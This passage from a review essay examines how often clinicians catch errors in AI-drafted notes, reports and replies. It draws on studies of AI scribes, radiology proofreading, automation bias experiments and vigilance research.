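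The results also don't give a detection rate. The eight errors in the signed reports may include planted errors that the readers left in and errors the readers made themselves. Other planted errors may have remained in the reports without being counted as clinically significant. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, work part-time for a company that sells AI for radiology.

Acosta and colleagues called for a large trial with real AI drafts that would vary the type and frequency of errors. Studies of live use measure the combined performance of clinician and tool, not how many errors the clinician catches. HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025) reports on a cohort study at Northwestern University in which radiologists used AI drafts for X-rays in their daily work. They finished their reports faster, and clinical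 quality did not fall. If the drafts were mostly right, quality could have been maintained whether the radiologists caught most of the errors or very few.

### Why physicians' own reports leave out what they miss

Hospitals that introduce a drafting tool often ask the physicians who use it to report errors, and the results tend to be reassuring. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot at UC Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months and rated a sample of their own draft notes. They judged 94.7% of the 356 rated notes to be free of significant errors, meaning errors they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

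The other 19 notes show that physicians do catch dangerous mistakes. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another recommended that the patient start aspirin for ankle pain, although the physician had not proposed it. A third left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

But the physicians were the only people counting errors, so these figures include only the errors they noticed. A physician who stopped reading the drafts would have reported none. Suppose the physicians at UC Davis noticed a third of the serious errors, as in Biro's experiment, and no note had more than one. Then 57 notes, or 16%, would have had a serious error, and the pilot would still have reported 94.7% of notes as free of them. If the physicians had noticed 80% of the serious errors, about 7% of notes would have had one. The ratings do not show what share the physicians noticed.

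The physicians, who were volunteers and early adopters, were probably more attentive than usual while rating, since the form asked them about omissions, inventions and other specific problems. But they worked largely from memory. The median delay between the visit and the rating was 3.9 hours, and for a quarter of the notes it was more than 21 hours. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the delay and the physicians' perspective could have biased the ratings, and suggest that future work compare notes with transcripts.

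The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes from the pilot. Physicians had left 14.9% of them unedited. Many of those drafts may have needed no changes, so this figure is not a reliable measure of careless signing. In the rated sample, 68% of notes had no problems, so if the two samples are similar, physicians were editing most of the drafts in which they would have reported nothing wrong. Much of that editing must have been a matter of taste. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which is too wide a range to reflect differences in the drafts alone.

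Taylor and colleagues propose that hospitals track the share of unedited notes for signs of declining vigilance. A sudden rise would be worth investigating, though it could also mean that the vendor had released a better model.

Examining the edits doesn't solve the problem. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at UC Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 edited passages, of which 40% involved tests, procedures and other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses. Changes to wording or tone were much less common. A typical correction changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg.

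This is good evidence that clinicians who edit are often correcting substance as well as wording. But it can't give a detection rate, because the sample included only edited notes, and the researchers compared each draft with the clinician's final version, which would still contain any error the clinician had missed.

Stanford's test of AI hospital summaries has the same limitation. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) describes a ten-week pilot by Grolleau and colleagues on a ward with 11 senior physicians. The tool wrote a summary overnight and emailed it to the physician, who could use, edit or ignore it. Physicians used some of its text in 57% of 384 discharges.

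Clinicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries, rating 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Missing information was the most common problem, at 25%, followed by factual mistakes at 20% and invented content at 2%. Some of the missing information was about events that happened after the tool wrote its draft overnight, and a physician who had seen the patient that morning could easily add it.

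Each statement in the summaries linked to its source note, and the physicians never reported an incorrect link. The links may all have been correct, or the physicians may not have opened them. The 2% figure for invented content is uncertain for the same reason. Williams and colleagues found inventions in 42% of emergency summaries written by GPT-4. The Stanford tool used a newer model and checked its own drafts for inventions, which probably lowered the rate. But the Stanford physicians may also have caught fewer inventions, because they were trying to discharge patients, while the reviewers in the earlier study were evaluating summaries.

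Grolleau and colleagues concluded that such tools may be used in active care with minimal risk to safety, but the evidence supports only the claim that the physicians who used the summaries noticed few dangerous errors in them. The study would have exposed a tool that regularly made obvious and serious mistakes, though plausible errors could have passed unnoticed.

### A range for ordinary review

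The evidence was not much stronger by late 2026. In October, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) pointed out in *From authoring to editing* that evaluations of AI scribes in clinics concentrate on time and workload and don't measure whether clinicians catch errors in the notes. They are most concerned about trainees. In the study of 8,581 clinicians at five US centres, residents who adopted a scribe saved 94 minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled time, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all adopters. According to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in scribes' notes. Residents did most of the reviewing in the New York and chest CT experiments, but those experiments used other kinds of draft, and neither produced a detection rate for residents.

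For now, the best single estimate is that ordinary review catches a third of plausible errors, with a reasonable range of a fifth to a half. This estimate rests almost entirely on Biro's experiment, and the range is wide mostly because the experiment was small. It applies to physicians reviewing a batch of short drafts, most of them correct, about patients whose cases they have not recently worked through themselves.

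Clinicians probably catch a larger share of errors when they already know the case well and the error is conspicuous, as with the splint in the Korean notes. They may catch a smaller share after a long hospital stay, when they would have to search the chart to find a discrepancy, though nobody has measured this. Having been in the room should help clinicians catch errors in visit notes that contradict a clear memory, but not errors in details they have forgotten.

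The estimate also assumes that the reviewer's main task is to finish the document. Radiologists who were asked specifically to look for errors planted in 200 reports caught between 80% and 89% of the errors, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

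## How many errors reviewers catch when told to look for them

The figures of 80% to 89% come from *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 radiology reports and mixed these with 100 unaltered ones. Six radiologists then proofread the set, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society that published the study. The two senior radiologists caught an average of 89.3% of the errors, while the attending radiologists (qualified specialists) and the residents both averaged 80% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2024).

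These rates are more than double the one-third that physicians caught when they reviewed AI-drafted messages. But other researchers who asked people to hunt for errors have mostly found lower rates, and the errors in their tests often differed in kind from those in AI drafts.

### Proofreading radiology reports

*Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with head CT reports. The human readers caught 33% to 69% of the factual errors and took 82 to 121 seconds per report, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

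In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists reviewed 100 Chinese emergency reports. Half the reports were sound, and the other half contained 64 planted errors in total. Six radiologists worked without examples and found 36% to 73% of the errors, with an average of 59%. The other six had six example reports and found 52% to 94%, with an average of 70%. The two groups were different people, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

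No reader raised false alarms in more than 8 of the 100 reports. The best reader found 60 of the 64 errors and raised false alarms in two reports, while the worst found 23 errors and raised false alarms in four, so the best reader was better at telling errors from correct text, not just more suspicious. Two attending radiologists in the group without examples found 69% and 66% of the errors, but they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. They would have agreed more if the misses came from a few very hard errors that everyone missed, so many of the misses were probably lapses of attention.

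Planted errors may differ from the ones people make in practice. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined real ones. Two radiologists with 18 and 21 years of experience searched 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming for errors. A junior radiologist had drafted each report and a senior one had reviewed it during routine work, but 4.6% still contained at least one error.

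Three other radiologists then looked for errors in 300 of the flawed reports, which contained 335 errors and came from only one of the study's two hospitals. The radiologist with ten years of experience found and correctly classified 67% of the errors, the one with six years 53%, and the one with three years 45%. The scoring was strict, because a radiologist who spotted an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit. The errors were also probably harder to catch than average, since a senior radiologist had already missed them.

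Readers in these experiments proofread text. Those in the Kunming test had no images or clinical history, and Wang and colleagues counted only errors that a reader could identify from the report itself. A reader can catch a report that describes a fracture in the left leg and then diagnoses one in the right, but needs the scan to find the error if both passages say "left" and the fracture is on the right. Most of the errors in these experiments were visible slips and internal contradictions, so the results are little help in estimating how often reviewers catch errors that they can find only by checking the source.

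### Comparing a report with a correct version

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) took 100 reports of chest and abdominal CT scans and had a language model write three altered versions of each, with up to seven planted errors per version. Two radiologists independently compared each altered version with the original and logged every error they saw, without knowing which errors the team had planted.

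The radiologists logged more errors in versions that contained more, averaging 70% to 84% of the number planted. These percentages only compare counts, and they may overstate the share of planted errors the radiologists found, because some of the logged errors may have been differences the model introduced by accident while rewriting.

The radiologists also rated only 29% of the errors they logged as clinically significant, although the team had intended every planted error to be. If that share held throughout, the number of significant errors they logged was only about 20% to 24% of the number the team thought it had planted. The result depends heavily on whose standard defines an error, even when the reader has the correct report to compare against.

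The comparison in *RadMatch* is easier than any check a clinician could make in practice, because a clinician who signs an AI draft never has a correct version to compare it with, and at best has a transcript, chart or scan.

### Errors that take medical judgement

To catch the two missed emergencies in Biro's experiment, the physician had to work out what was wrong with the patient. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tested errors of this type. Each of its texts was either correct or contained one error in a diagnosis, a treatment, the next step in care or the organism behind an infection. One text describes a woman whose hands had been painful and stiff for six weeks, starting a few days after a respiratory infection, and ends "Methotrexate is given." The correct drug was prednisone, but the sentence reads normally, and only a doctor who thinks about the case would object to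 it.

Two doctors checked 569 of these texts, about half of which contained an error. One doctor correctly judged whether there was an error in 80% of the texts, and the other did so in 72%. When they also had to identify the wrong sentence, their scores fell to 66% and 67%, respectively.

These scores include credit for recognizing error-free texts, so they overstate how many errors the doctors found. The doctors located a little over half of the errors if each of them recognized 80% of the error-free texts, but only about a third if they recognized all of them. In about 14% of the texts, the first doctor correctly decided that there was an error but picked the wrong sentence. Some physicians in Biro's study similarly edited a flawed reply but left the error in.

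Journal editors have tested their peer reviewers in the same way. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%.

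The comparison is inexact because a peer reviewer advises an editor and doesn't have to list every fault. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to continue. But reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, and stopping early after finding grounds for rejection can't explain what they missed. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

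People in simulations may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. Godlee's trial also offers some evidence on this, because one group of reviewers received the paper as an ordinary request and did not know they were in a study. They did no worse than the other reviewers by any statistically significant margin.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

Reviews of AI scribes, such as *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), sometimes cite a more encouraging result from real practice. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Two sets of people reviewed the notes, and the physicians who signed them made only a small part of the improvement.

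Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The team compared every version of each note with a careful transcript it had made from the recording.

| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
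|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors from 468 to 41, or by 91%. Physicians then reduced it from 41 to 21, or by 49%. Transcriptionists therefore accounted for about 96% of the total reduction.

This doesn't prove that transcriptionists are better reviewers, because they had the recording and the raw text, which contained many obvious errors. In one, the software wrote "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5 days". The physicians had to find the errors that remained, and they typically signed about a day after the text came back to them. One of these errors was in an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, which the physician had dictated should be taken every four hours as needed.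 The software omitted "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

The physicians' 49% is a useful measure of ordinary sign-off because it comes from real notes, and nobody had asked the physicians to take part in a test. It is based on only 41 errors, so the 95% interval is about 34% to 64%. It is also a net change, so it would not show any new errors that the physicians introduced. It is somewhat higher than the one-third in Biro's experiment, perhaps because these physicians were reading their own words about their own patients.

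Some physicians can't have read their notes very carefully before signing them. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

Even people whose only task is to find errors miss many of them. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two annotators independently marked errors in 33 of the notes. Together they marked 329 errors, but only 171 were marked by both. Most of the other 158 were trivial changes to everyday words, though 32 involved clinical information.

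### What explains the gap

Looking for errors differs from signing off a draft in at least four ways that could affect the detection rate. The reviewer has different instructions, may have more time, usually sees more errors, and often sees different kinds of errors. Tests of deliberate searching vary widely in the time allowed and in the number and kind of errors.

| Test | Documents with an error | Time per document | Share of errors found |
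|---|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | 50% | 25 seconds (fastest reader) | 80% to 89% (averages by rank) |
| Shen and colleagues | 50% | 109 to 193 seconds | 36% to 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100% | 56 to 68 seconds | 45% to 67% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 100% | Nearly two hours | 29% to 33% (averages by paper) |

Lack of time can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. The fastest reader in the Gertz experiment needed only 25 seconds per report, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Schroter's peer reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, and missed about 70% of the major errors. In the Kunming test, the slowest radiologist found the fewest errors but was also the least experienced. None of these researchers varied the time the same reviewers had for the same documents,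 so a clinician who now spends ten seconds on a draft might well catch more in sixty.

**Error frequency.** People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, but frequent errors don't guarantee good detection. Every report in the Kunming test was flawed, and the three radiologists still failed to find and correctly classify 33% to 55% of the errors. The two senior radiologists had searched all 95,582 reports, fewer than one in 20 of which had errors. When one flagged a report, the other had independently flagged it about 79% of the time. This suggests that experienced people can search fairly consistently even when errors are uncommon, but it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught, because errors that both missed would not appear in the figures.

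**Kind of error** is the only factor whose effect the data can isolate, because a single reviewer often meets several kinds of error under the same instructions and in the same sitting. Schroter's reviewers found biased randomisation far more often than errors about the study's context. A German experiment provides a cleaner comparison, but it tested four language models and no radiologists, so it adds nothing to the human detection rates. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) planted 397 errors in 100 of 120 reports and gave the models identical instructions. The models found 88% of the numerical errors but only 70% of the errors of interpretation.

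The kind of error probably explains much of the gap between Gertz's radiologists and Biro's physicians. Proofreaders can catch many errors by comparing two parts of a report, without knowing anything about the patient. Peer reviewers who had to judge whether a method was sound found about as few errors as Biro's physicians did.

None of these studies measured the effect of the instruction directly, by giving clinicians the same drafts and asking half to sign them and half to search for errors. The closest evidence comes from the Shen experiment, in which readers who worked with examples found 85% of left-right errors and the other group found about 61%. Both groups found a little over 60% of omissions, which in this study were mostly findings that a report described but left out of its conclusion. Knowing what to look for may help most with errors that a reader can check mechanically, but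 this is tentative because each group had only six readers.

Asking clinicians to be more suspicious probably wouldn't make them perform like the best proofreaders, because suspicion alone also leads to many more false alarms, and Shen's readers raised few.

Both studies included misspellings, which allows a rough comparison. Shen's readers, who were searching for errors, found about two-thirds of the misspellings in their reports. In Biro's experiment, at most seven of the 20 physicians corrected the misspelt medicine name before sending the reply. Both errors were visible on the page, so the kind of error is less likely to explain the difference, and the instruction to look for errors may well have mattered. But some of Biro's physicians may have noticed the misspelling and left it because it seemed harmless, whereas a proofreader would have marked it.

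## When a wrong draft changes the clinician's own judgement

A physician who signs a faulty draft might have made the same mistake without it. Automation bias covers only the errors that the clinician would have avoided without the draft. Measuring it therefore requires detection or error rates on the same cases with and without the machine's output. Biro's experiment had no comparison group, so it measured only the rate with the output.

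### Bias, complacency and anchoring

Take the draft reply in Biro's experiment that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. A physician could approve it for several reasons:

- A plain miss: the physician would have read the message as a stomach bug with no draft on the screen.
- Complacency: earlier drafts were fine, so the physician skims the message and never weighs the symptoms.
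- Anchoring: the physician reads the message closely, but starts from the draft's answer and takes each symptom as a sign of a stomach bug.

Complacency and anchoring are two ways the physician can arrive at the wrong answer. Automation bias refers to the result, so an error from either one counts if the physician would have recognised ketoacidosis unaided.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard review of the older research, mostly on automation outside medicine. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to do nothing when the machine fails to prompt them. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions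 do not prevent automation bias. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests the AI altered their search as well as their final decision.

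In an experiment described in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about as much in both cases. Anchoring or a general habit of deferring to advice would produce this pattern, but special trust in machines would not. The New York experiment is also consistent with this, because its residents left more invented content in AI drafts without knowing which drafts were the AI's.

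Researchers can also ask clinicians why they changed their judgement. In *The Impact of AI on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram reading after seeing the AI's output. Some said the AI's output had alerted them to a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence in a reading, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than eye tracking.

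### The same X-rays with and without AI

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of automation bias in radiology. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. In each session, they decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

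The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw the word "normal" or "abnormal" on each image and heard the experimenter read it aloud. They believed an AI program had produced these labels, but a member of the team had chosen them. Twelve were deliberately wrong, with four cancers labelled "normal" and eight X-rays without cancer labelled "abnormal".

The team also told the radiologists in one session that it would keep the AI results on file, and in another that it would delete them. In the last session, the results stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

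| Session | Cancers missed (the four labelled "normal") | Needless scans recommended (the eight labelled "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers without AI, so nearly all of the misses with AI count as automation bias. But they recommended needless scans about half the time even without AI, so the wrong label accounts for only about 40% of those recommendations in the session where the results stayed on file ((86.0 − 51.4) / 86.0).

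Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with an AI result that stays on file, because the disagreement could be used against them in a legal dispute. The evidence is modest. Needless scans were more common when the result stayed on file (p = 0.03), but the difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04), which is puzzling because the four cancers labelled normal had no box. The researchers' explanation is that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity could also explain the improvement.

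The study was small. Six radiologists took part, and the team excluded one who had suspected its real purpose. The remaining five each read X-rays of four cancers per session, giving 20 readings of cancers. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but they correspond to about zero or one missed cancer without AI and four to seven with it. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 0.4% to 16.0% without AI, and from 9.4% to 39.6% for the session with boxes. The order of sessions is less of a concern for the main result, because familiarity with the X-rays should have reduced misses after the first session, but misses rose.

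The team had also picked cancers that radiologists were likely to find unaided. This provides a clear test of whether wrong AI results can do harm, but little evidence about difficult cases. An older study that Bernstein and colleagues cite suggests that the harm extends to difficult cases too. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) used mammograms with cancers that detection software had failed to mark. Readers without the software identified 46% of these cancers, and a separate group who used it identified 21%.

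### Whether experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown suggested ratings presented as coming from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

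When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These drops don't measure automation bias, because nobody read the 12 mammograms without a suggestion. If those mammograms were harder than the others, accuracy would have been lower anyway, and probably lowest among beginners. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence, because difficulty alone wouldn't push readers towards the AI's particular answer. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced readers followed it more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 and 1.2 for the more experienced groups. The size of the effect in practice is still unknown because, as *Augmentation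 or erosion?* points out, a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 wrong suggestions in 40.

The smaller experiment in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage is based on 30 ratings, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the experts. Experience probably protects against wrong advice, but Dratsch and colleagues' results give little reason to think it protects completely.

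### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Diagnosing from a written case is closer to checking a draft reply. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

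Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations contained no errors for half of the physicians, while the other half had recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

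Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the physician's top diagnosis alone was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was twice as large, about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the difference among those who consulted it was about 40 points on the cases with flawed advice. Both estimates could be too high, because a physician who noticed an error in one case may have stopped trusting good advice in the next, which would have lowered scores on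 the cases with sound advice too.

The more serious problem is that every physician in the trial had access to AI. A physician who ignored the flawed advice and worked alone could still have scored lower than a colleague who had the right answer on screen. The 14-point difference therefore combines automation bias, which is the harm from bad advice, with the separate effect of losing the benefit of good advice.

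Other trials give conflicting hints about the balance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Goh and colleagues found access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic scores (76% with it, 74% without). If good advice helps so little, most of the 14 points would reflect harm. But some later trials suggest that physicians with AI training may gain more from good advice. A study by Jabbour and colleagues, which did measure clinicians without AI, gives clearer evidence of harm. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline.

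In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians were still vulnerable to errors in the advice after 20 hours of training, which included practice in critical evaluation. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### Wrong advice that physicians couldn't see

Counting every agreement with a wrong AI suggestion as automation bias overestimates the bias, because people and models can make the same mistake independently. Some researchers use this measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), for example, classified a radiology resident's answer as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect category or recommendation.

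In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) report a study in Spain in which 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with conditions that are difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The physician could see the suggestions in 140 consultations, assigned at random. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the physician could not see them.

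When physicians could see the AI's leading suggestion, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). Most of the matches in the first group would therefore probably have happened even if the physicians hadn't seen the suggestion. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 37, so the trial doesn't establish that seeing the wrong suggestion had any effect.

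The published totals also allow a comparison closer to the definition of automation bias, in which clinicians get answers wrong that they would have got right without the AI. When the AI was wrong, physicians apparently gave the correct first diagnosis in 14 of 47 consultations (30%) if its suggestion was hidden, and in 6 of 51 (12%) if they could see it. These figures are correct only if the researchers counted the physician's and the AI's diagnoses as matching whenever both were right. The counts are small and unadjusted, but the difference is in the same direction as the reported result.

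Correct suggestions had a similar influence. When the AI was right, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 64% of consultations with the suggestion hidden and 82% with it visible. Showing the suggestion raised agreement by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong. If that is more than chance, the physicians moved towards the AI's answer without distinguishing much between good and bad suggestions.

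The physicians still did better overall with the assistant. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. They couldn't look anything up in either condition, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in a clinic. One of the paper's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

### When accepting the draft is rational

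Despite concerns about automation bias, those results support the view that leaning towards the AI's answer can be reasonable even if some errors get through.

Whether it lowers the total number of errors depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *G* the gain in the clinician's accuracy in those cases, and *L* the loss in accuracy when the AI is wrong. Using the AI reduces total errors if

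*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Two more studies help show how much this threshold varies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-rays, then reconsidered their answers with AI feedback. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) tested pathologists on classifying liver cancers. On the hardest cases, the pathologists were right 76% of the time unaided. With the model's help, they were right 94.7% of the time when the model was right and 31.0% when it was wrong.

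| Readers | Gain when AI is right (points) | Loss when AI is wrong (points) | AI must be right in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray interpretation, all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% of cases |
| X-ray interpretation, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
| Simulated consultations, first diagnosis | 18 | 18 | 51% |
| Liver cancer, hardest cases | 18.7 | 45.0 | 71% |

The liver cancer threshold is approximate. It uses the unaided score on all of the hardest cases, but the cases that misled the model may have been harder for people too. The participants who read X-rays committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have limited how much accuracy they lost. In the simulated consultations, the AI was right 62% of the time, above the 51% threshold, and the physicians' first diagnoses were indeed correct slightly more often with it. That assistant ran on GPT-4o, and a current model would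 probably exceed the threshold by more.

By the same reasoning, deferring to drafts at sign-off can reduce the total number of errors even though the reviewer catches fewer of the drafts' mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. A sceptical reviewer catches 60% of these but also spoils 4% of the sound drafts by changing something that was right, leaving 20 missed errors and 38 new ones, for a total of 58. A more trusting reviewer catches only 30% but spoils 1% of the sound drafts, leaving 35 missed errors and about 10 new ones, for a total of about 45. At these rates, the trusting reviewer leaves fewer errors as long as fewer than about 9% of drafts are faulty. If 200 of the 1,000 drafts were faulty, the trusting reviewer would leave 148 errors and the sceptical one 112.

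The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats all errors as equally harmful. In the example with 50 faulty drafts, the trusting reviewer misses 15 more errors but makes about 28 fewer needless changes. If a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a needless change, the trusting reviewer does more harm overall. Missing a case of ketoacidosis does far more than twice the harm of a needless edit to a sound reply.

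Breast screening presents the same trade-off. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support reduced radiologists' sensitivity by 7% and raised their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, by 28%. In ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, this would mean many fewer false alarms and probably fewer errors in total, but more missed cancers.

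Some physicians would defer to AI much more. In a JAMA essay of August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI alone is consistently better than people at a task, adding a person to correct it tends to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the four rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI, and that two of them have business interests in medical AI. The trial by Goh and colleagues fits their argument, since GPT-4 alone scored 92% while physicians who could consult it scored 76%. Those physicians would have done better by accepting the model's answers more often.

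Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases with a known answer, as acknowledged in the essay. It also supports a different safety case from the one hospitals make for sign-off, because if clinicians accepted every draft, the hospital would have to show that the tool was accurate enough without review.

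## Rare errors and fading attention

A more accurate drafting tool leaves the reviewer fewer errors to find, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. They may also miss more the longer they look. These two effects are separate, and the evidence for each is different.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect a smaller share of rare signals the longer one monitors for them. A physician who signs 60 drafts in one sitting and catches a smaller share of the errors in the last 20 than in the first 20 shows a vigilance decrement. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long one has been working. A physician who catches a smaller share of the errors when three of the 60 drafts are faulty than when 30 are shows a prevalence effect.

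### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their screens the longer they flew. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like face in single steps and reported the occasional double step.

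The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Across later studies, at least half of the eventual loss came in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did not.

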